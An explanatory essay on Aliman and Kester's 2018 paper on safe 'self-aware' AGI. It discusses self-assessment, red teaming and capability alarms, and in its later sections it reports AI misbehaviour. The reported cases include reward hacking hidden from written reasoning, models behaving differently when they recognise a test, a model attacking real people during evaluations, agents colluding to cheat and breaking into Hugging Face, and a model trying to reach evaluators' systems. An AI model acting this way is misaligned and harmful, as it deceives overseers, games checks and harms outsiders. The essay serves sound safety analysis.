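# Aliman and Kester's "Hybrid Strategies Towards Safe Self-Aware Superintelligent Systems" (2018)

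## What the paper proposes and the problem it addresses

"Hybrid Strategies Towards Safe 'Self-Aware' Superintelligent Systems" is a short conceptual paper on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester published it in the proceedings of AGI-2018, the eleventh in a series of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the range of tasks a human can. They ask the developers of a future AGI to build it to assess and manage itself, to attack and measure it regularly, and to improve the ethical and cognitive abilities of the people who set its goals.

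The conference took place in Prague in August 2018. The paper takes up eleven pages of the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Iklé, Franz and colleagues (2018). The programme committee accepted 19 of 52 submissions as long papers for talks and ten more as posters. Aliman and Kester present a series of arguments about what would probably help, most of them worded with "might" or "could". They report no experiment, give no formal model, and do not describe how to build the AGI they discuss.

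In 2018 Aliman was at the University of Stuttgart and Kester was at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, in The Hague. Kester designs AI systems, and had earlier worked with colleagues on mobile observation systems and on sensors that share information over poor connections. The paper's notion of self-awareness comes from that engineering background. TNO's *Autonomous systems in the real world*, which describes its work on robots and self-driving cars, likewise uses the term to mean a system's reliable assessment of its own competencies. Aliman had written in 2017 about people who might merge human and machine intelligence for malicious ends, and the 2018 paper is also concerned with deliberate malice throughout. The two have kept working together, and Utrecht University lists a joint book chapter from May 2025.

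### The two halves of alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as people intend. Aliman and Kester divide it into value specification and error tolerance, following *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Value specification means stating the intended goals as an objective function, a mathematical rule that scores what the system brings about. Error tolerance means designing systems that avoid large side effects and bad incentives even when that rule is imperfect. Both terms go back to an earlier MIRI agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014).

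Suppose a household robot's owner asks it to tidy the living room. A programmer has to turn "tidy" into something the robot can compute, and might score it by how few objects remain on the floor and the table. The robot can then earn a perfect score by throwing everything in the bin, including a passport and a child's half-finished jigsaw. The robot has worked as programmed, but the score left out things the owner cares about. Value specification is the attempt to include them.

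Making the robot more intelligent would not solve this by itself. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a system can understand what its makers intended without being motivated to do it, much as people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction still use contraception. The robot could accurately predict its owner's dismay and still throw away the passport, because the dismay does not lower its score.

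Designing for error tolerance means assuming that the score is still wrong somewhere. A tolerant robot might put doubtful items in a box instead of the bin, and it would let the owner switch it off, though this is hard to arrange. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for a tidy room and nothing if the owner stops it halfway. It then scores higher by keeping the owner away from the switch. If the programmer instead awards 20 points for a shutdown, the robot scores higher by provoking one. Awarding exactly what it would have earned by carrying on removes both incentives, but leaves the robot with no reason to keep the switch working. Soares and Fallenstein call this the "shutdown problem", and regard the equal-points approach, which they credit to Stuart Armstrong, as only a partial solution. A later talk, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, also pairs the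 scoring problem with the shutdown problem, using the example of a machine that has to fill a cauldron and a button that suspends it.

Taylor and colleagues say that the division can blur, because people's values already include avoiding a catastrophe caused by a programmer's mistake. If the robot asks before it discards a passport, it learns something about the goal and also limits the damage in the meantime.

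Aliman and Kester changed two things when they borrowed MIRI's terms. Soares and Fallenstein had listed a further challenge, highly reliable agent design, which is how to build an agent that dependably pursues whatever goals it has. They thought it offered the most questions that researchers could already work on. Aliman and Kester assume an AGI that acts on goals and leave that problem aside, although a system that judges itself by its goals is of little use unless it holds to them. They also widened the meaning of error tolerance. For Soares and Fallenstein it centres on corrigibility, which Everitt, Lea and Hutter explain in their 2018 survey, *AGI Safety Literature Review*, as whether an agent will cooperate when people try to fix a mistake in it. Aliman and Kester also include quick adaptation and resistance to attack, so a robot that recovers well from its own mistakes is error-tolerant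 in their sense, but might still try to stop people from switching it off.

Some researchers now doubt that value specification is a well-formed task. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment presumes a stable and identifiable set of human values, that the problem has no solution when made concrete, and that where a solution seems possible, it would not necessarily prevent harm. The first objection applies to Aliman and Kester, who write of values that people "really intend" and need to become aware of. If people have no settled set of values, better self-knowledge will not produce one. The objection does less damage to their case for error tolerance, which never relied on getting the goals exactly right.

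*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) proposes an approach related to error tolerance that gives institutions more of the responsibility. Society would treat the introduction of autonomous systems as a social experiment, using controlled trial and error, and people would decide whether to adapt or stop it when nobody can credibly limit or justify the remaining risks. Aliman and Kester also want people in the loop, but they value self-management partly because a machine can react when there is no time for a human to step in.

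### The argument in three steps

Aliman and Kester begin with error tolerance. They expect that an AGI that assesses its own performance, adjusts its behaviour and reports both to specified people would be easier to inspect and quicker to recover from trouble. The household robot might notice that it has begun to drop cups, slow down, and tell its owner why. But the robot measures its performance against the goals it already has. If its score counts only objects on the floor, it will judge that it is doing well when it bins the passport, and better self-management will make it bin things faster. Aliman and Kester acknowledge that self-awareness alone is "far from representing a panacea" and that most of its benefits depend on the quality of the goals.

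Self-awareness also does not guarantee protection against an attacker who tries to deceive the machine, or against flaws its developers overlooked. Aliman and Kester therefore borrow from cybersecurity. They propose that developers design for hostile conditions from the start, and that an outside red team, a group that attacks a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, keep attacking after the AGI is in use. Such a team might discover that a certain pattern printed on a parcel makes the robot mistake the parcel for rubbish. They also call for regular tests to track how capable the AGI is becoming, and a separate safeguard to stop it from forming harmful goals of its own.

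The developers then repair what the red team finds, but with the same assumptions that shaped the goals. If everyone on the team thinks a tidy room is an empty one, they may see the full bin as a success. Human enhancement is meant to address this problem by helping the people who write the goals understand their own values and biases better and state those values more exactly, through training and later perhaps through technology.

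Aliman and Kester say that research on this last step is scarce because most alignment researchers study how machines could learn values from people, not how people could get better at knowing those values. The literature of the time seems to support this. Everitt and colleagues found seven clusters of problems that recur across research agendas: value specification, reliability, corrigibility, security, safe learning, intelligibility and societal consequences. Self-assessment and red teaming fit easily under intelligibility and security. None of the clusters covers the developers' own competence, so human enhancement is probably the most distinctive part of the proposal.

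Aliman and Kester identify the lack of good goals as soon as they have described self-awareness. Testing does little to supply such goals, and they offer an answer only in the last step, human enhancement. The paper's direct contribution to value specification therefore depends almost entirely on enhancement technologies that they describe as still in their infancy.

The argument is also circular. Aliman and Kester suggest that the AGI could help to train its own developers, and might later devise ways to improve their thinking. But if its goals are slightly wrong, its teaching may be wrong in the same way, and the people it has taught would find it hard to notice. Aliman and Kester reply that developers would periodically check the AGI for safety, and that each side would improve the other. How much this helps depends on the checks. Soares and Fallenstein hold that even extensive testing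 is insufficient for a smarter-than-human system without a formal understanding of why it should behave well, and that nobody can safely delegate any AI problem to a highly intelligent agent with incentives to deceive its programmers. Aliman and Kester cite that agenda but don't answer its warning about delegation. Their safeguard against self-interested goals would partly answer it, but nobody knows how to build one.

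None of this refutes the weaker claim Aliman and Kester make, that the measures together could raise the odds of a safe outcome, but it does make the size of the gain hard to judge. They expect the measures to reinforce one another, but a single faulty goal could undermine several of them by corrupting the robot's self-assessment, then the tests it runs on itself, and finally the lessons it gives.

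### "Hybrid", "superintelligent" and the missing goal function

Aliman and Kester use "hybrid" in two senses without defining it. The first describes their whole framework, which combines measures for the machine with measures for its makers and draws on systems engineering, cognitive science and cybersecurity as well as AI. The second describes a possible superintelligence, an intelligence far above the human level, that would be part human and part machine. Aliman's later doctoral thesis explains the first sense more plainly. According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence*, the strategies are hybrid because researchers cannot analyse AI systems in isolation and have to consider human nature and the interaction between people and machines. TNO uses "hybrid AI" differently, for software that combines machine learning with symbolic reasoning and expert knowledge, and the 2018 argument does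 not depend on such software.

Großmann uses the word even more broadly, for whole societies of humans and machines, and argues that much of the harm will come from their interactions and feedback loops, even where no single system is to blame. Aliman and Kester mostly consider a single machine, its development team and its attackers.

The paper's scope is narrower than its title suggests. Aliman and Kester put "self-aware" in quotation marks because they mean self-assessment and self-management, and they make no claim about consciousness. "Superintelligent" refers to what might eventually emerge from human-level AGI, which is the subject of their proposals. They want tests that raise an alarm when the system's abilities grow unusually fast, and a safeguard against a runaway increase, but they do not work out how people would control a system that was already far more capable than they are.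 Taylor and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a solution is unsatisfactory in the long run if it depends on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. A human red team would struggle to meet this standard because it can only try the attacks and situations that humans think of.

Aliman and Kester call for a goal function that reflects desirable human values, and say that trained and perhaps enhanced people could write it. The paper's largest omission is that it does not say which values the function should contain, whose they should be, or how to settle conflicts between them, for example between an owner who wants a clear floor and a child who wants the jigsaw left alone. Aliman and Kester acknowledge that the choice of goals remains highly debatable. They returned to it a year later in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), which sets out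 a way for a society to write and revise such functions.

### Completeness and openness

Aliman and Kester do not claim that their framework is complete or that it would guarantee the safety of an AGI, let alone of a superintelligence that grew out of one. They call their list of security measures non-exhaustive and say that it could not make an AGI free of risk. They say they hope to show that AI safety needs several disciplines and to encourage a broader view of alignment.

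Aliman and Kester end by calling on researchers to make their work on self-aware AGI and human enhancement open source and share it across communities, rather than leave it to companies, the military or a presumed elite of developers. One reason to agree is the risk of concentrated power. Soares and Fallenstein warn of an extraordinary moral hazard if a few operators had total control over a superintelligent system, and a small group that had also enhanced its own abilities would presumably be even harder to hold to account. Openness might also bring a wider range of worldviews to the people who choose the goals, as Aliman and Kester want.

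But the same closing passage urges readers to take malicious actors seriously, and the two demands are in tension. Publishing a method for tricking an AGI into unethical acts helps defenders repair the AGI, but it also helps anyone who wants to repeat the trick. Aliman and Kester argue elsewhere in the paper that abstaining from ethical enhancement would not stop malevolent people from pursuing unethical enhancement. That is a reason to do the research, but not obviously a reason to publish all of it. They do not say whether some findings should stay private, or who would decide.

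## Building a system that assesses and manages itself

Aliman and Kester define self-awareness, for their own argument only, in terms of self-assessment and self-management. They define self-assessment as a set of processes through which the AGI determines by itself how well its functions perform with respect to its goals. These functions include its physical parts, internal cognitive processes, abilities and resources. They define self-management as the ability to use what it learns from self-assessment to adapt its real-world behaviour on its own in order to reach those goals. They also presuppose that the AGI can communicate its findings and choices to specified people. The definition applies to any AGI that acts towards goals, has sensors and actuators (parts that act on the world, such as motors), and can communicate with humans in some way, whatever its architecture.

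Psychologists would call most of this metacognition. The review *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines metacognition as the ability to monitor and regulate one's own cognitive processes, and reserves "self-awareness" for recognising one's own identity and limitations. The two abilities in Aliman and Kester's paper correspond roughly to monitoring and regulating, but also cover motors and batteries. Aliman and Kester add reporting to people, and much of their safety argument depends on it.

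### From sensor networks to AGI

The definition goes back to Kester's work on observation systems, which are networks of radars, cameras and other sensors, often on moving ships or vehicles. Van Foeken, Hiemstra and Kester (2009) name traffic management, crisis management and defence as fields where such networks increasingly need to adapt to changing surroundings. These networks usually collect more data than they can transmit or process in time, so they have to select which data to transmit and process.

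In 2014 Kester and Ditzel, in *Maximising Effectiveness of Distributed Mobile Observation Systems in Dynamic Situations*, gave that selection a mathematical form. They divided a system into functions, such as sensing, assessing the situation, planning and acting, and gave each function a manager, a piece of software that can switch algorithms, adjust parameters or choose which data to process. For each action *a* that is possible in the function's current state *s*, the manager calculates a reward:

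R(s, a) = U(s, a) − Cp(s, a) − Cc(s, a)

Here U is the utility of the new output to whichever function will use it, Cp is the cost of computing it and Cc is the cost of transmitting it. The manager picks the action with the highest reward. The function that will use the data determines U by working out how much better it could do with the new data than with the old, and passes U back to the supplier. This is how the goals of the whole system reach each of its parts.

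One application was a drone that searches terrain for objects. When it finds one, it can fly an extra round to identify it better, but this uses fuel and so shortens the rest of the search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better identification is worth 5 points and a new discovery 10, and that the extra round shortens the search path by 2 km, on which the drone would find 0.3 objects per kilometre. The extra round would gain 5 points but lose 2 × 0.3 × 10 = 6, so the drone continues its search. Kester and Ditzel also report sea trials in which an underwater vehicle hunting for naval mines successfully adjusted its own survey pattern, where the main resource used was battery power. In the earlier *Real-time common awareness in communication constrained sensor systems* (2009), Van Foeken, Kester and van Iersel had each member of a network weigh the value of its own data against the resources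 and delay involved in sending it. In a group of frigates, for example, each ship decides whether a new radar measurement is worth sending to the others.

All these systems use self-awareness to make good use of scarce resources. Their internal reports go mainly to other parts of the same system, where a misleading report would be useless. Aliman and Kester apply the idea to safety, where the reports go to people who may want to correct or stop the machine.

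In *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018) argue for this ability in any autonomous machine because programmers cannot write a procedure for every possible failure and situation. The state-action space, the set of all combinations of circumstances and responses, would grow too large. A vehicle with 20 components that either work or fail can be in 2²⁰ conditions, about a million, without counting differences in weather or traffic. Werkhoven et al. therefore want machines to work out a response when the unexpected happens, and people to supply a goal function that specifies the utility of every possible outcome.

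That moves much of the difficulty into the goal function. Unlike a set of procedures, a formula can score outcomes that nobody listed, but the scores are only sensible if its terms and weights still hold in those cases. The people who write the formula can't foresee those cases any better than people writing procedures could.

### A vehicle with a failing camera

In an invented example, a self-driving vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h when dirt on its camera cuts its range of view to 30 m. It needs one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², so it travels 13.9 m before braking and 19.3 m while braking, about 33 m in all. If a stationary obstacle came into view at 30 m, the vehicle would hit it at roughly 20 km/h. Through self-assessment, the vehicle detects the shorter range and calculates that it can no longer stop in time. Through self-management, it slows to 40 km/h, at which it can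 stop in about 23.5 m. It then reports to its operator that the camera has deteriorated and it has reduced its speed.

Li and colleagues describe a vehicle that would assess itself but not manage itself. Its monitoring subsystem supervises operating parameters and reports errors but cannot change how the vehicle drives. They call such monitoring passive. The operator would learn about the dirty camera, but the vehicle would continue at 50 km/h.

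Suppose that the programmers of the first vehicle cared too much about punctuality. They deduct 100 points for each minute of delay and 10,000 for a collision. The vehicle has 6 km left, which takes 7.2 minutes at 50 km/h and 9 minutes at 40 km/h, so it would lose 180 points by slowing down. If the chance of meeting an obstacle it cannot stop for is 1 in 1,000 at the higher speed and almost zero at the lower one, it loses only 10 points on average by keeping its speed. The vehicle therefore stays at 50 km/h and reports that it is performing well, which is true by its own goals. If the programmers had deducted a million points for a collision, it would have lost 1,000 points on average by keeping its speed, and the same calculation would have made it slow down.

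An operator could still catch the mistake by comparing the raw figures, a 30 m view and a 33 m stopping distance, if the report included them. Aliman and Kester define self-assessment as assessing performance with respect to the goals, and a report that covers only this would not show the mistake.

Engineers could also take certain limits out of the trade-off. In *Critical headway estimation under uncertainty and non-ideal communication conditions*, Kester, van Willigen and de Jongh (2014) proposed a safety check for adaptive cruise control, the system that adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead. The check estimates in real time the critical headway, the time gap the car needs in case the one in front brakes hard, and allows for uncertainty about the vehicles and for lost messages between them. If a check like this overrode the points, no amount of punctuality could make up for the missing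 3 m. But engineers would have to think of each such limit beforehand, and self-awareness was appealing because it might handle problems they had not foreseen.

### The seven advantages and their premises

Aliman and Kester list seven advantages that self-awareness might bring to AI safety: transparency, explainability, trustworthiness, controllability, fast adaptation, cost-effectiveness and extensibility. They give no measurements for these, and each depends on a premise they leave mostly unstated.

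Aliman and Kester expect the AGI to be transparent because it lets its designers see important parts of its internal processes. This requires its reports to be honest and complete. They also expect it to be explainable because it manages itself on the basis of a transparent assessment and can document its decisions. The documented reasons have to be the ones that actually produced the decision, rather than a plausible story invented afterwards. Better explanations might then make people more willing to accept the AGI and to test it in a greater variety of real environments. This helps only if people's trust depends on the system's actual reliability. Otherwise, a fluent explanation might get an unreliable vehicle permission to drive on more roads.

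Controllability would come from a steady exchange between the AGI and the people who supervise it. They have to understand its reports in time to act on them, and the AGI has to accept their corrections. Self-awareness does not guarantee that it will. Fast adaptation is for emergencies that leave no time for a human to step in, so the AGI has to read the situation correctly on its own. Aliman and Kester suggest the AGI might avoid unwanted scenarios more effectively when the environment gives negative feedback. The punctual vehicle gets almost no negative feedback, because on most days the road is clear and it arrives on time. The two advantages also conflict somewhat, since people have less control over an AGI that adapts faster than they can follow.

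Aliman and Kester argue that a system that assesses and manages itself is cost-effective because its errors are easier to trace, it is easier to maintain, and it can adapt itself to work well in any situation. They see no obvious way this would reduce security. Kester (2012) had made a narrower claim in a set of slides, that adaptivity is more efficient for systems that have to perform in a wide variety of situations. Both claims assume that self-assessment uses fewer resources than it saves, and the newer one also assumes that it creates no new weakness. Kester and Ditzel concede that passing utility functions between the parts of a system can become a substantial load. The security claim also looks too strong, because if a vehicle slows down whenever it detects a camera fault, anyone who can imitate a camera fault can slow it down.

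Because the system is extensible, developers could add a model of human cognition, which the AGI would use to present information in ways that account for people's biases and limits. This assumes that the AGI would use the model to inform people, but the same knowledge would also help it mislead them. Li and colleagues count deception and manipulation among the risks of increasingly aware AI systems.

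### Is the system transparent "by design"?

Transparency is the most important of the seven, because explainability depends on it directly and trustworthiness and controllability depend on it indirectly. Aliman and Kester write that a self-aware AGI is "by design" not a black box, unlike many AI systems of their time. But they already assume an AGI that can communicate its findings and choices, and one that reported falsely or left things out would arguably not count as self-aware in their sense. The claim is therefore close to true by definition, and it doesn't help a developer build such an AGI or tell it apart from one that only appears to report honestly.

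Even engineered systems do not always meet the definition. Kester and Ditzel start by assuming that a manager has full knowledge of the internal state of the function it manages. They later relax this assumption, because a function may run on dedicated hardware whose internals the manager cannot access. They then add software to estimate the hidden state and treat whatever remains unknown as uncertainty in the calculation. The estimate may be good enough for choosing actions, but it is a weaker basis for transparency because the manager is reporting an inferred state.

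Combining reports with self-management creates a further difficulty, which Aliman and Kester do not discuss. A self-managing AGI adapts its behaviour to reach its goals, and its reports are part of that behaviour. Suppose the operator recalls the vehicle to the garage whenever it reports a dirty camera, and the vehicle then loses 500 points for lateness. The vehicle scores higher if it leaves the camera out of its reports, although nobody programmed it to deceive. Developers could try to set the points so that the vehicle loses nothing from a recall, but this resembles the equal-points approach to the shutdown problem and has the same flaw, because the vehicle would also gain nothing by reporting. Checking the reports against evidence that the AGI does not control seems more promising, but the transparency would then come at least partly from the outside check.

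### Self-reports from language models

In 2018 this was mostly a theoretical worry. Researchers can now examine self-reports from large language models, which can describe their own abilities or write out their reasoning before they answer. It helps to check whether a model is right about how well it is likely to perform separately from whether it is right about how it reached a particular answer.

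Some of the evidence on likely performance comes from calibration, which compares how confident a model is with how often it is correct. If a model gives 80% confidence for each of 100 answers and about 80 are right, it is well calibrated. Li and colleagues cite work on calibrated confidence and conclude that current AI systems increasingly show rudimentary metacognitive monitoring, including an ability to evaluate and revise their own operations. They also relay the objection that apparent self-awareness could be sophisticated pattern recognition. Test results can also depend on how a prompt is worded, test material may have been in the training data, and the methods are not robust enough across contexts.

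The objection hardly matters for some purposes. A model that has learned that it tends to fail at long multiplication can usefully warn its user without any access to its own internal states. But Aliman and Kester's case for transparency depends on reports that explain how the model produced a particular wrong answer, which such a warning does not do.

Google has published evidence on whether written reasoning reveals what a model is doing. Developers reward a model for good results during training, and sometimes it finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's approach to safety and security for its model Gemini 4 Argon. The figures on reward hacking come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which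 Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that go with hacking increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

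If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. A supervisor who only counted mentions would have seen them fall from 89 to about 80 and thought the behaviour was improving when it was getting worse.

Google also looked at a comparable run that hid the reasoning, so that training no longer put direct pressure on it. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline. The result does not imply that the model planned to deceive anyone, since training could have favoured reasoning that mentioned hacking less simply because it scored better. A single small run also does not show how strong the effect would be in a larger model, and even at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts.

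This is awkward for Aliman and Kester because they want developers to use the AGI's reports to improve and control it. An obvious way to correct a learning system is to train it against any bad behaviour its reports reveal. Google's run suggests that this can make the reports less informative, so developers would have to avoid training on some of what they read, throughout the system's training.

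Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, can control its written reasoning better than any current model, according to a benchmark called CoTControl. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist. The better a model can shape its reasoning on demand, the weaker that reasoning is as evidence of what drives its answers.

Language models differ considerably from the systems that inspired the 2018 definition. In Kester and Ditzel's framework, a manager compares explicit numbers for utility and cost, so it could report the same numbers that determined its choice. A language model normally has no separate manager. The same network produces both the answer and the account of it, and training shapes both. The findings on language models therefore do not refute the idea that an engineered system could report accurately. But Aliman and Kester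 do not specify an architecture, and if an AGI grows out of language models, its developers cannot assume that its reports are accurate.

### Robots that judge their own ability

In *Can I do it?*, Sijs, Hernandez-Corbato and colleagues (2024) describe a robot, built at Delft and TNO, that more closely matches what Aliman and Kester had in mind. Sijs and colleagues note that knowledge about how well a robot performs a task usually sits in engineering reports that the robot cannot access. Their approach, Self-X, puts this knowledge in a database that the robot consults and updates while it works. For each component, the database records the conditions it needs and how accurate its output is. The robot uses the connections between components and their measured performance to estimate the performance of the whole system.

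Aliman and Kester illustrate the idea with a fire brigade's robot that searches a house for victims. It can look for people with a camera, which works well in daylight, or listen for them with a microphone and speech recognition, which works better in the dark when the house is quiet. The robot chooses between these configurations by assessing which suits the current conditions and which is accurate enough for the task. In their real-life implementation, a robot could report whether it was able to do a specific task with the desired performance.

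Earlier work had achieved only parts of this. Sijs and colleagues discuss TOMASys, a model engineers had used to manage the configuration of an underwater vehicle. It can detect internal failures but cannot relate them to outside conditions, and it classes each component only as available or unavailable. In the invented example, it might detect a broken camera but miss the effect of fog. RobustSENSE, a system for automated vehicles, does estimate how reliable each component is in the current environment, so it could detect the fog. But its designers fixed the task and configuration in advance, so it could not switch to another way of sensing the road.

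People can check a report from a robot like Self-X more easily than one from a language model. If the robot reports that it cannot search a room by camera, an engineer can compare the measured light level with the camera's requirements. Even if one of the robot's components were a neural network that nobody understands, the robot could report accurately on the network's reliability, provided that it could measure how well the network performs. Self-assessment can therefore be useful without transparency, which supports the paper's case for error tolerance but weakens its claim that a self-aware system cannot be a black box.

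Self-X is still far from the self-awareness of an AGI. It assesses all known configurations for a task, so engineers have to describe the components and relevant conditions beforehand. Werkhoven and colleagues, however, wanted self-awareness for situations that nobody had foreseen. TNO lists recognizing previously unidentified objects and situations as a separate aspect of its research. The robot also assesses only whether it can do a task, not whether the task is a good one. With the punctual vehicle's goals, it would look for the configuration most likely to arrive on time.

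## Testing the system and training the people who set its goals

Aliman and Kester propose four safeguards in addition to a self-aware AGI's own reports: development that assumes the system will be attacked, an external red team, regular measurement of the AGI's cognitive ability, and a barrier against self-interested goals. They explain the purpose of each but rarely say what result would count as failure, so a developer could run every test and still not know when to stop.

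### Attacks before and after deployment

Aliman and Kester think developers should begin by testing the AGI against attacks that already work on simpler systems. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err, such as a pattern on a parcel that makes the household robot mistake it for rubbish. Aliman and Kester require, at minimum, that no known attack of this kind cause a security-relevant error when the corrupted input reaches the AGI's sensors. Failure is easy to recognise, since the robot fails if a published attack still makes it throw the parcel away.

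They also call for a new field to study "adversarial examples for AGIs". An AGI acts on conversations and plans as well as images, so an attacker might send the robot a forged letter in which the landlord orders the flat cleared by noon. Failure is harder to define here than when the robot judges whether a parcel is rubbish, because whether it should have believed the letter depends on what a sensible person would have done with it.

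After deployment, an external red team would periodically attack the AGI in the real world while its developers, the "blue team", defend it. Aliman and Kester want outsiders because developers tend to overrate their own system's robustness and miss its weaknesses. The red team could put the AGI in unfamiliar situations to provoke unethical actions. It could also use social engineering on the developers, manipulating them to gain information or access. For example, a red team member posing as a customer might learn that the developers had not considered homes with children, and then design an attack involving toys.

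A successful attack on the AGI is a good result for the exercise because it reveals a weakness. The exercise fails if the team finds nothing because it tried too little, or if a weakness returns after the developers have repaired it. Developers can measure progress by timing the attackers. According to the UK government, red teamers at its AI Security Institute (AISI) needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, equivalent to going from ten minutes to nearly seven hours. But a determined attacker could easily spend that long, and the red teamers could still bypass every system they tested.

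Aliman and Kester hope that the AGI will eventually learn to run such attacks on itself. Testing would then take little effort and could be done often, but the AGI would be attacker, defender and possibly examiner. A self-test would need a scorer that the AGI cannot influence, and some current systems do try to influence their scorers.

### When the system recognises the test

A red team learns little about everyday behaviour if the system behaves differently whenever it suspects a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team gives the household robot 1,000 chances to misbehave. The robot suspects a test in 950 of them and behaves perfectly. It misbehaves in five of the other 50, so the team records a failure rate of 0.5%. In a home where the robot suspects nothing, the rate would be 10%.

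This is now a practical problem. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. The AI company Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal states to measure how often awareness of a test affects what the model does. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that such awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts Anthropic audited for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, so a reader cannot tell whether the audits made the model look better or worse than it is.

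A model that suspects a test may behave well to pass, or it may behave badly because it believes that nobody real can get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found the second pattern when they investigated an incident at UK AISI, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In simulated replications, it often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so the belief in a simulation cannot fully explain the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning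 mentions a simulation.

Aliman and Kester's own proposals might make the AGI better at recognizing tests. They suggest training it to identify situations that are likely to involve known threats, and an AGI that is good at this would also notice many of the red team's exercises. That is welcome if the red team only wants to know whether the AGI resists attacks, but it makes it harder to find out what the AGI does when it thinks it is unobserved.

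### Tests that cause harm

More realistic tests are harder to recognise as tests, but they can do real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

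Anthropic assessed several such incidents and called the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept trying to solve the exercises and never tried to conceal evidence. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary users, but less so for red teams, because their job is to create unusual situations.

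A larger incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents did. Staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators looked almost entirely at one week of activity, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well its safeguards had worked. Their findings, though informative about the agents' conduct, therefore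 give little evidence about which precautions would have prevented it.

For Aliman and Kester, a test fails when it misses a weakness. These incidents suggest that a test can also fail by exposing a weakness in a way that harms an outsider. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By October it had resumed most of its work with tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions in tests and internal use, and it cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

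These are sensible responses, but a closed environment is probably easier to recognise as a test. Aliman and Kester's red team would attack an AGI already at work in the real world, where nobody can simply disconnect it from its surroundings. However, Aliman and Kester also recommend simulating undesirable scenarios during development, and a developer could reserve the most dangerous provocations for that stage. The other provocations would require people who can stop the AGI during an exercise.

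### Measuring ability and blocking self-interest

Developers also need to know how capable the AGI is to choose suitable security measures. Aliman and Kester want an automatic program to test it regularly and raise an alarm if it detects "cognitive anomalies", meaning unusual increases in ability. They suggest Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human in conversation, and computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's test based on visual illusions.

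Yampolskiy proposed using visual illusions to test a machine for qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as how red looks. The examiner shows the machine new illusions and asks what it sees. For example, two identical grey squares look different to people if one has a dark background and the other a light one, but a machine that only compared brightness values would report that they match. If a machine reports the same misperceptions as people across many new illusions, Yampolskiy infers that it has experiences. Aliman and Kester leave that inference open. They value the test because developers might learn how an AGI perceives from its errors, as psychologists do with humans.

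This is plausible as a diagnostic tool but seems weak as a measure of ability. A simple vision program could share the grey-square illusion if it processes contrast roughly as the eye does, and a very capable machine could avoid it by measuring the squares. The alarm would then go off for the simple program and miss the capable one.

An alarm for sudden rises also misses slow ones. If it goes off when a score rises by more than 5% in a week, an AGI that improves by 4% every week never triggers it, even though its score is about 7.7 times as high after a year. A fixed upper limit would catch this. Neither kind of alarm helps if the score itself is wrong. Cheating can inflate an AGI's score, and deliberate underperformance would lower it. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, UK AISI describes a model that kept trying to cheat on a cyber test the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve.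 The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

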